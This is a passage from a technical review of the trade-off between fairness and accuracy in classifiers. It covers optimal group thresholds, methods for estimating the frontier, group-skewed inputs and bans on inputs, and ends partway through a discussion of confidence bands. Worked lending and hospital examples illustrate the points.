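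Menon and Williamson (2018) proved the general result in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*. The best rule under a fairness measure of this kind is a threshold on the outcome probability, with a correction that can differ from person to person. The result also covers group-blind rules, for which the correction depends on how strongly a person's record points to one group. If the groups are equal in size and q(x) is the probability that the person belongs to A, the threshold is 1/2 + λ(2q(x) − 1), so it stays at 1/2 for someone whose record gives no information about their group. A preprint of the same work, *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017), shows that the cost of fairness depends on how closely the outcome probabilities align with the group probabilities.

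*Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) extends the formula to give the two kinds of mistake different weights, which moves the starting threshold from 1/2 to another value c. If a missed illness counts five times as much as a needless treatment, c is 1/6. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) derives similar corrections for several attributes at once, such as race and sex.

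### An example with eight types of applicant

Suppose a lender's applicants come from two groups of equal size. Each group has four equally common types, and the lender knows each type's probability of repaying. These probabilities are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 in group A, and 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 in group B.

The most accurate rule accepts the three types above 1/2. Its accuracy is the average chance of being right over all eight types:

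(0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 8 = 0.7625

It accepts 50% of group A and 25% of group B, a gap of 25 percentage points. Reversing the decision for any one of five types would close the gap.

| Change | Accuracy lost (points) | Gap closed (points) | Accuracy lost per point of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept B's 0.4 type | 2.5 | 25 | 0.1 |
| Accept B's 0.3 type | 5 | 25 | 0.2 |
| Reject A's 0.7 type | 5 | 25 | 0.2 |
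| Accept B's 0.1 type | 10 | 25 | 0.4 |
| Reject A's 0.9 type | 10 | 25 | 0.4 |

Accepting B's 0.4 type loses the least accuracy, leaving it at 73.75%. So λ is 0.1, and the formula gives thresholds of 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B. B's 0.4 type is exactly at its threshold, so the lender can accept any share of these applicants. To allow a gap of 10 points, for instance, the lender would accept a random 60% of them, for an accuracy of 74.75%. *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (Alabdulmohsin, 2020) proves that the best fair rule may need this kind of randomisation, but only at the thresholds.

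The slope also depends on the sizes of the groups. If B made up 10% of applicants, its 0.4 type would be 2.5% of the population, and accepting it would lower accuracy by half a point instead of 2.5 points. λ would fall to 0.02, even though repayment would be no easier to predict in either group. A flat curve can therefore mean only that the disadvantaged group is small, so it is not a reliable sign of good data on that group.

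Equal opportunity leads to different thresholds, because accepting someone affects the true positive rate only if they would repay. The penalty for accepting someone in group A becomes λη(x)/π₁A, where π₁A is the share of the population that belongs to A and would repay. The thresholds are 1/(2 − λ/π₁A) for A and 1/(2 + λ/π₁B) for B.

In the example, the most accurate rule accepts 76.2% of the people in group A who would repay and 50% of those in group B. Accepting B's 0.4 type raises B's rate to 75%, again at a slope of 0.1. Rejecting one in 28 of A's 0.7 type closes the remaining 1.2-point gap with the least loss of accuracy, at a slope of 0.15. Accuracy ends at 73.57%, slightly lower than under demographic parity. Equal opportunity can therefore reduce accuracy more than demographic parity does when predictions are imperfect.

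### Estimating the limit from outcome probabilities

Nobody hands a real lender the values of η, so the lender has to estimate them. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, need only two facts about each person: their group and a soft label, which is an estimate of η between 0 and 1. The method doesn't use the features or train a fair model. It works as follows:

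1. Split the records into two parts, and use the first to estimate the group shares.
2. Pick a trial value of λ and calculate the thresholds.
3. On the second part, count how many people in each group are above their threshold. This gives the selection gap.
4. Estimate the error by averaging 1 − η over the people accepted and η over those rejected.
5. Raise λ if the gap is too large, lower it if the gap is smaller than necessary, and repeat.

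This is bisection, the same repeated halving that Sakata and Fukuchi use. For demographic parity, λ never needs to exceed the larger group's share of the population, because at that value the rule already accepts or rejects that entire group.

The method assumes that the soft labels are the true probabilities and that they vary smoothly, with no clumps of people at one value. The eight-type example breaks the second assumption. Its gap drops from 25 points to zero as λ rises past 0.1, so bisection never finds a gap of 10 points. The guarantees also apply to a fixed λ and don't automatically carry over to bisection, which uses the data to choose each new value. For a given λ, the number of records that guarantees an accurate threshold can grow sixteenfold when a group's share halves.

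Sharma and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data, on photographs labelled by several people, and on Adult with probabilities from a logistic regression. Over five runs, their estimated limit was better than the curves from the reductions approach and two other fair training or threshold methods, as a limit should be. But under demographic parity, the errors reported for a fourth method, MIFPO, were below the estimated limit in almost all cases. The team attributes this to MIFPO optimising a different quantity that tends to lie below any achievable error. That explanation is plausible for the synthetic data, where they could calculate the true probabilities, but on Adult their own curve is only as accurate as the probabilities from the logistic regression.

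The method in *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) needs even less information. Two rules that accept the same share of people at each outcome probability in each group have the same expected accuracy and the same selection gap. The frontier therefore depends only on how the probabilities are distributed within each group, not on which person has which probability. With an estimate of those distributions, an analyst can try every pair of thresholds on a fine grid and keep the undominated pairs. This gives an outer bound for every rule that uses the same features, however it was trained. An auditor could compare a lender's system with the bound without building a rival system.

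Wilms and Heitz also let the designer score decisions by how much they help or harm people. In one synthetic example, a positive decision is worth 1 to a person with the positive outcome and −1 to anyone else, as with a drug that saves the sick but has severe side effects for the healthy. Over most of the frontier, the best rule for one group accepts people below a threshold instead of above it, so it treats the patients least likely to be ill. This extreme form of levelling down can't happen under demographic parity, which counts every positive decision as equally good.

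They also compared their approach with PF-SMG, a training method that doesn't use group membership, on 40,222 Adult records. Group thresholds on a logistic regression gave higher accuracy throughout. At the most accurate end, both groups should have a threshold of 1/2, so access to group membership can't explain the difference in accuracy there. PF-SMG had accepted some people below the threshold and rejected some above it. At a selection gap of 5 points, it was in effect using different thresholds for the two groups, even though it had no access to group membership. PF-SMG therefore missed the frontier, but the logistic regression's curve is not the frontier either, since a better predictor could exceed it.

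### Comparing predictions with features

With two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, Wang and colleagues describe a classifier by eight numbers: the chances of a positive and a negative prediction for each combination of group and true outcome. Accuracy and the usual fairness measures follow from these numbers, so a computer can search over them instead of over all possible classifiers. Because the method doesn't rely on thresholds, it can handle several groups, outcomes and fairness limits at once, with or without group membership as an input.

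The difficulty, which the team also found in Kim and colleagues' diagnostic, is that many sets of eight numbers don't belong to any real classifier. For instance, if the features contained no information about group or outcome, any classifier would be equally likely to make a positive prediction in all four cases. To exclude the impossible sets, the team uses a theory that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s for comparing sources of information. One source is more informative than another if a person using it can achieve every result that the other source makes possible. A model computes its predictions from the features, so the predictions can't be more informative than the features.

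A betting game provides a test of this. Someone who sees the features must be able to win at least as much, on average, as someone who sees only the predictions. In the eight-type example, a gambler who knows each applicant's type and bets on whether they will repay can win at most 76.25% of the time, so no classifier can be more accurate than that. In a second game, a correct bet still pays 1, but the gambler also pays a fee of 0.2 for each bet that a member of A will repay and receives 0.2 for each bet that a member of B will. The best average win is then 0.7375. For a classifier with no selection gap, the fees and bonuses cancel, so its accuracy can't exceed 73.75%, the limit found earlier. Without the limits set by these bets, the eight numbers would permit 93.75%, the level for perfect prediction.

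The algorithm finds useful bets automatically. It solves for the highest accuracy that satisfies the fairness limits, finds the set of bets that this solution violates most, adds it as a constraint and solves again. The estimate approaches the frontier from above, which Wang and colleagues call the "converse" side of the problem, while trained models approach it from below, the "achievability" side. If the estimate and the models' accuracy meet, the analyst has found the frontier, but if a gap remains, the models may be poor or the bound may be loose.

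| | Wang and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues | Wilms and Heitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the analyst estimates | Probability of each group and outcome, given the features | Each person's outcome probability | Distribution of outcome probabilities in each group |
| Use of group membership | Optional | Required | Allowed, so the bound may be out of reach for group-blind rules |
| Fairness measures | Several at once | Demographic parity or equal opportunity | One score at a time, so not equalized odds |
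| Outcomes | Two or more | Two | Two |

### When the probabilities are wrong

All three methods depend on estimated probabilities, and errors in them can make the estimated frontier too high or too low. Suppose the lender's model is overconfident. It gives the types in group A scores of 0.95, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.05, and those in group B scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.05. The scores rank the types correctly and lead to the best decisions, but accuracy calculated from them is 84.4% with no fairness limit and 79.4% with no gap, while the true figures are 76.25% and 73.75%. The estimated frontier is too high, and its slope of 0.2 is twice the true one. An analyst would wrongly conclude that fairness requires a large loss of accuracy and that existing models fall far short of what is possible.

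She can catch this error by checking the scores against recorded outcomes. Among people with a score of about 0.8, about 80% should be positive cases, a property called calibration.

But calibration alone isn't enough to find the true frontier. Suppose another model can't distinguish B's 0.4 type from its 0.3 type and gives both 0.35. That score is perfectly calibrated, since 35% of these applicants repay. To close the gap, the lender must now accept a random half of them, which lowers accuracy to 72.5% at a slope of 0.15. The calculated curve is achievable but lies below the true frontier, so the analyst would blame the data for a loss that a better predictor could avoid. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' result is an upper bound only if the estimation errors are small, and a model that misses real differences between people can push it below the frontier.

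### Sudden drops

The eight-type curve is a straight line because the lender can randomise. Without randomisation, selection rates can change only in steps of 25 points, so any tolerance below 25 points lowers accuracy directly from 76.25% to 73.75%.

Accuracy can drop much more when both groups must share one decision boundary. *A Theoretical Approach to Characterize the Accuracy-Fairness Trade-off Pareto Frontier* studies this under equalized odds, using a synthetic population with a single feature. The feature averages 10 for positive cases and 3 for negative ones in the first group, and 6 and −1 in the second. With separate thresholds, the trade-off curve became steep near complete fairness but had no break. With one shared threshold, fairness at first improved with little loss of accuracy, but then accuracy fell by more than 0.2 in a single jump, leaving both groups worse off.

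The break appears because the shared threshold reaches a point where moving it slightly in either direction makes the rule less fair. The only fairer thresholds are far away, where nearly everyone gets the same decision. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, accuracy beyond the break can't exceed what the better of the two groups' best classifiers would achieve if applied to everyone. This happens when the features only partly reveal group membership, as is usual for a group-blind rule.

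Wang and colleagues prove that if rules may be random, the best accuracy is a concave function of the tolerance, so it cannot drop suddenly. Randomising between the classifiers on either side of a drop would fill it in, as it would any other inward bend. An analyst who sees a sudden drop should therefore first suspect a restriction on the rule, and relax that restriction before looking for a fault in the data.

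### How much of the loss comes from the data

An estimate of the frontier lets an analyst separate aleatoric from epistemic discrimination. Suppose the lender trains a model with no selection gap and an accuracy of 71%. The most accurate rule scores 76.25%, so the model loses 5.25 points. Of these, 2.5 are aleatoric, because no rule using these inputs could close the gap with a smaller loss of accuracy. The other 2.75 are epistemic, and a better model could recover them.

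*A Theoretical Approach to Characterize the Accuracy-Fairness Trade-off Pareto Frontier* divides unfairness, rather than lost accuracy, into a part due to the data and a part due to the model. Data unfairness is the equalized odds violation that remains when each group has its own most accurate classifier, and model unfairness is the rest. In one synthetic example, data unfairness was only 0.017 and model unfairness made up most of the total. This division shows how unfair the most accurate classifiers are, but not how much accuracy would be lost by making them fair.

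Wang and colleagues used their bound to test whether developers still need better fairness algorithms. They cite a survey that found nearly 400 such algorithms, of which 123 change the data, 212 change the training and 56 adjust a model's output. They tested five algorithms on Adult, COMPAS, a German credit dataset and a survey of US high school students. The school task had four racial groups and five bands of mathematics scores. They measured fairness by equalized odds, ran their own algorithm for 20 rounds with six bets at a time, and evaluated each method on ten test sets.

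Two of the five methods, the reductions approach and FairProjection (which adjusts a model's predicted probabilities), can trace a whole curve. Both came close to the upper bound on all four datasets. Because the bound lies above the frontier and the trained models lie below it, this closeness is good evidence that the bound was tight and that little epistemic discrimination remained. It also fits Cruz and Hardt's finding that elaborate training methods didn't beat simple threshold adjustments. The team showed the closeness in plots but did not summarize it as a single number.

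The team deliberately made the test favourable. They trained on each full dataset and drew the test sets from the same records, treating each dataset as the whole population. They also simplified the features, for example by sorting ages in Adult into 12 ranges. The result shows that existing algorithms can find nearly the best trade-off when they have all the relevant data, but not that they will do so for new people after training on a small sample.

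The team then deleted each feature at random for 10%, 50% or 70% of women in Adult and of African-American defendants in COMPAS, while keeping the rate at 10% for men and white defendants. They filled each blank with the feature's most common value. As more entries went missing, the estimated frontier fell, and so did the curve of the reductions approach. Outcomes became harder to predict for the group with more missing entries, and the fairness limit then lowered accuracy for the other group too.

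The team counts this fall in the frontier as aleatoric, and no fairness algorithm applied to the filled-in data could reverse it. But filling the blanks with the most common value hid which entries were missing. A model that kept that information, or a better method of filling the blanks, might raise the frontier without new data. A hospital with patchy records should therefore calculate the frontier under more than one treatment of missing entries before concluding that the lost accuracy can't be recovered.

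## What the shape of the frontier says about the inputs

An analyst who trusts her estimate of the frontier can learn about her inputs from its shape. On a plot with Blue error on the horizontal axis and Red error on the vertical axis, the frontier can have an extra, upward-sloping stretch when the inputs are group-skewed. Along this stretch, both groups' errors rise while the gap between them closes. Liang and colleagues prove that this happens only with skewed inputs, so an analyst who finds such a stretch can conclude that her inputs are group-skewed.

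### Where the extra stretch comes from

Suppose a hospital's records fall into four kinds, and the hospital makes one decision for each kind. It starts with the rule that is best for Blue patients, then reverses its decisions one kind at a time.

| Decision reversed | Change in Blue error | Change in Red error | Blue error | Red error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
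| First kind | +0.02 | −0.06 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Second kind | +0.03 | −0.03 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Third kind | +0.07 | +0.01 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Fourth kind | +0.68 | +0.48 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The first two kinds of record mean different things in the two groups. Most Red patients with a given test result might be ill, but only a minority of Blue patients with the same result, so a decision that suits one group harms the other. Reversing these decisions moves the hospital along the ordinary, downward-sloping part of the frontier.

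For the remaining kinds of record, the same decision is best for both groups. The hospital can close the rest of the gap only by deliberately making the wrong decision on the third kind. This adds 7 errors per hundred Blue patients and 1 per hundred Red patients, which brings both error rates to 0.22. The frontier stops there because reversing the fourth decision as well would make everything worse.

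Liang and colleagues prove that the whole frontier has this structure when the hospital may use any rule. The designer ranks record types by the change in Red error per unit of added Blue error, reverses decisions in that order, and randomises to reach points in between. The downward part of the curve therefore comes from records on which the groups' best decisions differ, and the upward part from records on which they agree.

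A frontier doesn't always have an upward part. If reversing the second decision had shifted 12 points of error instead of 3, the errors would have moved from (0.12, 0.24) to (0.24, 0.12), passing through (0.18, 0.18). The hospital could then have equalised the errors without making any decision that was wrong for both groups.

### The theorem and why it holds

The theorem concerns three feasible points: the Blue-optimal point has the lowest Blue error, the Red-optimal point has the lowest Red error, and the fairest point has the smallest gap between the two errors. In the table these are (0.10, 0.30), (0.15, 0.21) and (0.22, 0.22). Blue patients have the lower error at both group-optimal points, so the inputs are skewed towards them. In the variant with the larger shift, each group has the lower error at its own optimal point, so the inputs are group-balanced.

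The fairness-accuracy frontier is the ordinary Pareto frontier between the two group-optimal points when inputs are balanced. If inputs are skewed towards Blue patients, it starts at the Blue-optimal point, passes through the Red-optimal point and continues to the fairest point.

The proof is mostly geometric. The feasible set is convex because the designer can randomise. From any point inside the set, the designer can lower both groups' errors by the same small amount without changing the gap between them, so only points on the set's lower-left edge can be on the frontier.

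With balanced inputs, the designer can also rule out the edge beyond the group-optimal points, which leaves the Pareto frontier. Above the Blue-optimal point, Red patients have the higher error, so lowering it helps them and narrows the gap. The same is true of Blue patients to the right of the Red-optimal point.

With inputs skewed towards Blue patients, the second half of that argument fails. To the right of the Red-optimal point, Blue patients still have the lower error, so lowering it further would widen the gap. The edge there rises with a slope below 1, so the Blue error grows faster than the Red error. To beat a point on this stretch, an alternative would have to lower the Red error by at least as much as the Blue error, which would put it below the edge, where nothing is feasible.

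The theorem settles some policy disputes. According to the published abstract by Liang and colleagues, a designer can justify reducing accuracy for both groups in the name of fairness if and only if the inputs are skewed. Suppose a university drops an informative test and its predictions get worse for every group. People who disagree about the change may simply weigh fairness differently if the inputs are skewed, but no weight on the error gap can justify the change if the inputs are balanced.

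### What makes inputs skewed

Skew commonly arises when the inputs predict better for one group. Liang and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Rothstein, which found that SAT scores predict later college grades better for high-income students than for low-income ones. Fallah and colleagues cite similar evidence from lending, where credit scores are a noisier signal of default for historically underserved groups.

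Inputs can predict outcomes better for one group without being skewed, though. Fallah and colleagues give an exact condition for balance in linear models with squared error, where each group's outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus noise that the inputs can't predict. The inputs are balanced if the noisier group's extra noise is no larger than the increase in the other group's error when the noisier group's best model replaces its own.

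Suppose a hospital predicts the severity of an illness from one blood marker, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both groups. Severity rises by 2 for each unit of the marker in Blue patients and by 1 in Red patients. A shared model with slope β then has an error of

Blue noise + (2 − β)² for Blue patients, and Red noise + (1 − β)² for Red patients

The Blue noise is 1, and the model that is best for Red patients would give Blue patients an extra error of (2 − 1)² = 1. The table compares two levels of Red noise.

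| | Red noise of 1.5 | Red noise of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors at the Blue-optimal slope, β = 2 (Blue, Red) | 1, 2.5 | 1, 4 |
| Errors at the Red-optimal slope, β = 1 (Blue, Red) | 2, 1.5 | 2, 3 |
| Slope that equalises the errors | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Error of each group at that slope | 1.56 | 3.25 |
| Inputs | Balanced | Skewed towards Blue |

Severity is harder to predict for Red patients in both columns. When the extra noise is 0.5, the hospital can equalise the errors by choosing a slope between the two groups' best slopes. When the extra noise is 2, the hospital has to use a slope of 0.5 to equalise them, which is too low for either group.

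Liang and colleagues describe two special cases of the condition. If the groups have equal noise, the inputs are always balanced, however much the groups' best models differ. If the groups have the same best model but different amounts of noise, the inputs are always skewed towards the group with less noise.

In the equal-noise case, a measurement error can affect one group without skewing the inputs. Suppose a laboratory's equipment reads the marker two units too high for every Red patient. The best model for Red patients corrects for this and predicts as well as before, so the inputs stay balanced. A shared model can't correct for it without misjudging Blue patients. This forces a compromise between the groups, but it doesn't give the frontier an upward stretch. An analyst who looked only for skew would therefore miss the faulty equipment.

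The frontier is also skewed when group membership adds nothing to the prediction once the rest of the record is known. The best decision for each record is then the same for both groups, so they share one optimal point. Either the groups have equal errors at that point, or the frontier slopes upward from it along its whole length. If group membership is unrelated to both the inputs and the outcome, every rule has the same error in both groups. The frontier is then a single point, and people choose the same algorithm whatever their views on fairness.

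### A signal that works for one group

Liang and colleagues illustrate skew with an example that can be solved by hand. The population has two groups of equal size, r and b, and half the people in each have the positive outcome. The only input is a yes-or-no signal that is always right for group r but right only 60% of the time for group b. Group r is in the same position as the Blue patients in the invented hospital.

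| Rule | Error in group r | Error in group b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ignore the signal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Group-aware rule that equalises the errors | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Following the signal is the best policy for both groups, so (0, 0.4) is the optimal point for each. A group-blind designer can close the gap only by following the signal less often. If she follows it for a random share s of people and tosses a coin for the rest, the errors are

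0.5 − 0.5s in group r, and 0.5 − 0.1s in group b

The gap is 0.4s, so it disappears only at s = 0, when the designer discards the signal. The frontier is the straight line from (0, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.5), and both groups' errors rise steadily along it. A designer who gives each group's error a weight of 1 would discard the signal only if she gave the gap a weight above 1.5.

A group-aware designer has a better way to equalise the error rates. She follows the signal for everyone in group b, but for group r she follows it 60% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Both groups then have an error rate of 40%. This is still levelling down, since group r's error rate rises from zero, but both groups do better than they would without the signal.

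### Two hospital datasets

Liang and colleagues looked for skew in two well-known medical datasets. The first, from a 2019 study by Obermeyer and co-authors, covers 48,784 patients. A hospital used these records to enrol the 3% of patients with the highest risk scores in an intensive care programme, using cost as a stand-in for illness. Liang and colleagues instead predicted illness directly, defined as having more than six active chronic conditions in the following year. They used 149 variables, including diagnoses, past costs, medications and biomarkers, and compared Black and White patients.

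The second dataset has 101,766 records of hospital care for people with diabetes. The algorithm used 25 variables to predict whether a patient would return to hospital after discharge, and the groups were women and men. For both datasets, the loss was the share of wrong predictions, and the algorithm could not use group membership.

To estimate each group's optimal point, the team trained a random forest on that group alone and measured its error on both groups. The figures are averages over five splits of the data.

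| Dataset | Forest trained on | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic illness | Black patients | Black 0.042, White 0.019 |
| Chronic illness | White patients | Black 0.049, White 0.018 |
| Diabetes | Women | Women 0.393, men 0.394 |
| Diabetes | Men | Women 0.393, men 0.393 |

In the first dataset, the error for White patients is less than half that for Black patients, even with the forest trained only on Black patients, so the inputs appear skewed towards White patients. In the second dataset, all four errors are almost the same.

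The team then tested both patterns with a method that Auerbach and co-authors proposed in 2024. It splits the data five times, using two thirds of the records to train an algorithm for one group and the rest to measure each group's error. For each split, it draws 10,000 bootstrap samples from the test records to get a p-value. A result counts as significant if the median of the five p-values is below half the significance level (0.025 for a test at the 5% level).

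For the chronic illness data, the null hypothesis was that the error for White patients is at least as high as the error for Black patients at the Black-optimal point. The White-optimal point needs no separate test, because the White error is no higher there and the Black error is no lower. The median p-value was below 0.0001 for both random forests and linear classifiers.

For the diabetes data, the team wanted to show that the errors were close, so they tested the null hypothesis that the errors differ by at least one percentage point at one of the two optimal points. The median p-value was below 0.0001 for linear classifiers but 0.0437 for random forests, which is significant only at the 10% level. The test can't distinguish balanced inputs from slightly skewed ones, but the distinction matters little in practice when the errors are this close.

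The team drew the frontiers using linear classifiers and replaced the error with the hinge loss, which is easier to minimise. On the chronic illness data, most of the frontier slopes upward. The two group-optimal points nearly coincide, as they do when group membership adds nothing to the prediction. In a further test, they were within one percentage point of each other in both errors, though one point is large relative to the White error of 1.8%. On the diabetes data, the frontier is almost a single point near the line of equal errors.

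Liang and colleagues read the first result as consistent with inputs that predict illness better for White patients, but their own figures suggest another explanation. Serious illness is more common among the Black patients, so a rule that predicts it for no one would be wrong for about 6% of Black patients and 2% of White ones. The forests reduce the error rate for Black patients by almost a third, to 4.2%, and the rate for White patients to 1.8%. Measured against this rule, the inputs help more with Black patients. The skew is real, but much of it could come from the difference in base rates, and better records for Black patients might not remove all of it.

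In the diabetes data, there is almost no trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but this isn't a sign of good data. It happens because the inputs are about equally weak for women and men. About 46% of the patients returned to hospital, so predicting that nobody will return would have a 46% error rate. With all 25 variables, the forests are still wrong for 39% of patients.

The team also drew the frontiers for group-aware linear rules. In both datasets, a designer who cared only about overall accuracy gained almost nothing from these rules, since the group-optimal points barely moved. A designer who cared only about the gap gained nothing either, because group-blind rules could already equalise the errors. Designers who cared about both did benefit. This is striking because, in the debate over race in medical algorithms, supporters of race-aware models have mostly stressed overall accuracy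 and opponents have mostly stressed equality.

### When a regulator should ban an input

So far the designer has chosen the algorithm herself, but regulators often control only its inputs. In 1997, for example, administrators at the University of California, Berkeley grouped law school applicants' test scores into intervals before passing them to the admissions committee. Some places have also stopped employers from using criminal history in hiring decisions.

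Liang and colleagues model this as a game between a regulator who cares about fairness and a builder, such as a hospital, who cares only about accuracy. The regulator can blur the inputs in any way, such as by deleting one, merging its values into bands or adding noise, and can do so differently for different people. The builder then chooses the algorithm with the lowest weighted sum of the two groups' errors.

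The builder can always ignore the inputs and make the same decision for everyone, so the regulator can't force an outcome the builder considers worse than that. This is the only limit on the regulator's power. For any feasible pair of errors that the builder prefers to ignoring the inputs, the regulator can replace each record with a recommendation to treat or not treat that produces that pair. The builder will follow the recommendation because nothing else does better.

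A regulator who controls only the inputs can reach every point on the frontier in the diabetes data, but not in the chronic illness data. Serious illness is rare in the chronic illness data, so a hospital that enrols nobody is right about nearly everyone, and it would rather do that than accept the accuracy loss at the fairest point. A regulator who wanted equal errors for Black and White patients would have to regulate the algorithm itself.

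**Banning group identity.** If the inputs are strictly balanced, meaning that each group has strictly the lower error at its own optimal point, a ban on group identity makes every regulator worse off, whatever weight she puts on fairness. If they aren't, at least one point on the frontier survives the ban. (The result assumes that the builder prefers both group-optimal points to ignoring the inputs.)

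In the example with four kinds of record, group-aware rules can combine the lowest Blue error with the lowest Red error, (0.10, 0.21), and their frontier runs horizontally from there to (0.21, 0.21). The Red-optimal point without group identity, (0.15, 0.21), lies on this line, so a regulator who prefers that point loses nothing from a ban on using group identity. Every other point on the group-blind frontier is worse than some point on the line. In the balanced variant, the group-aware frontier runs from (0.10, 0.12) to (0.12, 0.12), and even the Red-optimal group-blind point, (0.24, 0.12), is worse than the fairer end of that frontier. In this example, then, skew makes the ban harmless only for a regulator who prefers the Red-optimal point.

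**Banning another input.** When regulators can use group identity, banning any other relevant input also makes all of them worse off. An input is relevant if it changes the best decision for at least some people in each group. The result again assumes that the inputs are useful enough for the builder to prefer the group-optimal points to ignoring the inputs.

When a regulator can't use group identity, banning a signal can be the best policy. In the example of groups r and b, a builder who wants accuracy will use any information about the signal, which helps group r more and opens a gap between the groups' errors. A regulator who cares only about that gap therefore bans the signal and accepts an error of 0.5 for both groups. If she can use group identity, she prefers to keep the signal and blur it for group r, which lowers the error to 0.4 for both groups.

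Liang and colleagues prove that if she gives the better-off group's error at least as much weight as the gap between the groups' errors, she should release everything. If she gives the gap more weight, she should release full information about the worse-off group and add noise to the better-off group's until the errors are equal or as close as they can get.

They apply this to college admissions. A University of California task force found that test scores predict college success in every demographic group it examined, even after accounting for high school grades. A university that is allowed to consider race therefore has no reason to discard the scores, provided it can decide how to use them for each group. Since the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, a university that cares enough about equal errors across groups may prefer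 to exclude the scores, because it can no longer use them differently by race.

These results compare a ban with the best possible blurring of the input, but few regulators have such fine control. A regulator who must choose between a ban and full access can reach a different conclusion. In the example with four kinds of record, suppose the builder gives Red errors slightly more weight than Blue ones. The builder then chooses (0.10, 0.21) with group identity and (0.15, 0.21) without it. The ban helps neither group, but it narrows the gap from 0.11 to 0.06, so a regulator who cares mainly about the gap would choose it. Adding noise to one group's records may also be hard to defend legally. Liang and colleagues observe that two people who differ only in their group could then get different outcomes, even if the algorithm never sees their group.

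### Other measures, more groups and real samples

The link between skew and uneven prediction depends on measuring fairness by the error gap. Under demographic parity, even a perfect input can force a designer to harm both groups. With a perfect test, the invented hospital would have no errors and so no error gap. Group-aware rules could satisfy demographic parity with 90% accuracy. But because red patients test positive more often, a group-blind rule based on the test could treat both groups at the same rate only by ignoring the result, which would lower its accuracy to 50%. Better records wouldn't remove this conflict, because it comes from the base rates.

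Liang and colleagues extend their theorem to cases like this, where accuracy and fairness use different measures. The fairness-accuracy frontier is then the ordinary Pareto frontier if the fairest outcomes lie on the Pareto frontier. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) describes each algorithm by three numbers: the two groups' accuracy losses and the difference between their fairness losses. It derives a condition that holds exactly when the two frontiers coincide, and a way to test that condition on data.

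The theorem still holds if the designer measures fairness by the ratio of the two errors instead of their difference, but the upward stretch may be longer with skewed inputs. It also holds with a limit on the number of positive decisions, although the limit changes the feasible set. This matters for the chronic illness data because the hospital automatically enrolled only 3% of patients, and the analysis included no such limit.

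The theorem covers two groups. For more than two, Liang and colleagues suggest comparing each group's error with the average across groups. They expect a similar result but don't prove one. The result on what a regulator can achieve through the inputs depends on there being only two possible decisions, but the shape of the frontier doesn't.

The theory also assumes the whole population is known, but an analyst has only a sample. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) provides statistical tests for this setting, including one for whether leaving out group identity is optimal. A model trained on few patients from one group will usually have a higher error for that group, so the inputs can look skewed against it when the hospital only needs more records of the same kind.

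## How far an estimated frontier can be trusted

An estimated frontier can change noticeably when only the test set changes. Taufiq and colleagues trained one model on the COMPAS records and tested it on two random splits of the data. At accuracies between 62% and 66%, its fairness violation was higher on one split than on the other. Someone who didn't know that both curves came from the same model would conclude that one training method was better.

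### Small groups

The invented hospital has records for 200 patients. Moving from algorithm B to algorithm C lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, which is three patients. A different sample of 200 patients could easily show no loss.

An error rate e measured on n patients has a standard error of √(e(1 − e)/n), and a 95% margin is about twice that. These are the margins for algorithm A:

| Quantity | Patients used | Estimate | 95% margin |
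|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 200 | 0.70 | ± 0.06 |
| Blue error | 100 | 0.10 | ± 0.06 |
| Red error | 100 | 0.50 | ± 0.10 |
| Error gap | 200 | 0.40 | ± 0.11 |
| Difference in treatment rates | 200 | 0.04 | ± 0.14 |
| Difference in true positive rates | 100 (the ill) | 0.50 | ± 0.16 |

The fairness measures have wider margins of error than accuracy because each compares two smaller samples. Equal opportunity has the widest, since it uses only patients who are ill. The hospital's treatment rates looked nearly equal, but with so few patients the true difference could be well over ten percentage points.

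More records from the larger group don't help much. If the hospital had 900 Blue patients and still only 100 Red ones, the margin on the error gap would fall from 0.11 to 0.10.

Noise also pushes small gaps upwards, because an absolute difference can't be negative. If a rule is wrong for exactly 30% of each group in the population, the gap measured on samples of 100 patients per group will average about 5 percentage points instead of zero. The distortion is greatest at the fair end of the curve, so complete fairness can look harder to reach than it is.

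### Choosing the best of many models

Selection shifts the curve in the opposite direction, making the trade-off look better than it is. When an analyst trains dozens of models and keeps the undominated ones, some are kept partly because chance improved their measured results.

Suppose fifty models are all 75% accurate in the population, and the hospital tests them on the same 200 patients. Each score has a standard error of 3.1 points. If the sampling errors in their scores were independent, the best score would average about 82%. Models trained on the same records make many of the same mistakes, so the real effect is smaller. With a correlation of 0.75 between their scores, the best would average a little over 78%, still about three points above the model's true accuracy.

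This is why the recipe for tracing the curve keeps a third part of the data for the final test. The protection is lost if the analyst chooses again after seeing the result.

### A confidence band around the curve

Taufiq and colleagues define the curve as the lowest fairness violation that any model in a given class can reach at each level of accuracy ψ:

τ(ψ) = minimum of violation(h), subject to accuracy(h) ≥ ψ

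They put a confidence interval around it, using their loss-conditional network. The interval needs a calibration set, which is a batch of records that played no part in the training. The analyst then works as follows:

1. Fix a value of the penalty λ, which turns the network into one particular classifier.
2. Measure that classifier's accuracy on the calibration set and put an interval around it.
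3. Do the same for its fairness violation.
4. Combine the two into an interval for τ at that level of accuracy.

For step 2, one option is Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the distribution of the data. With n calibration records and a permitted failure rate of α, the margin is

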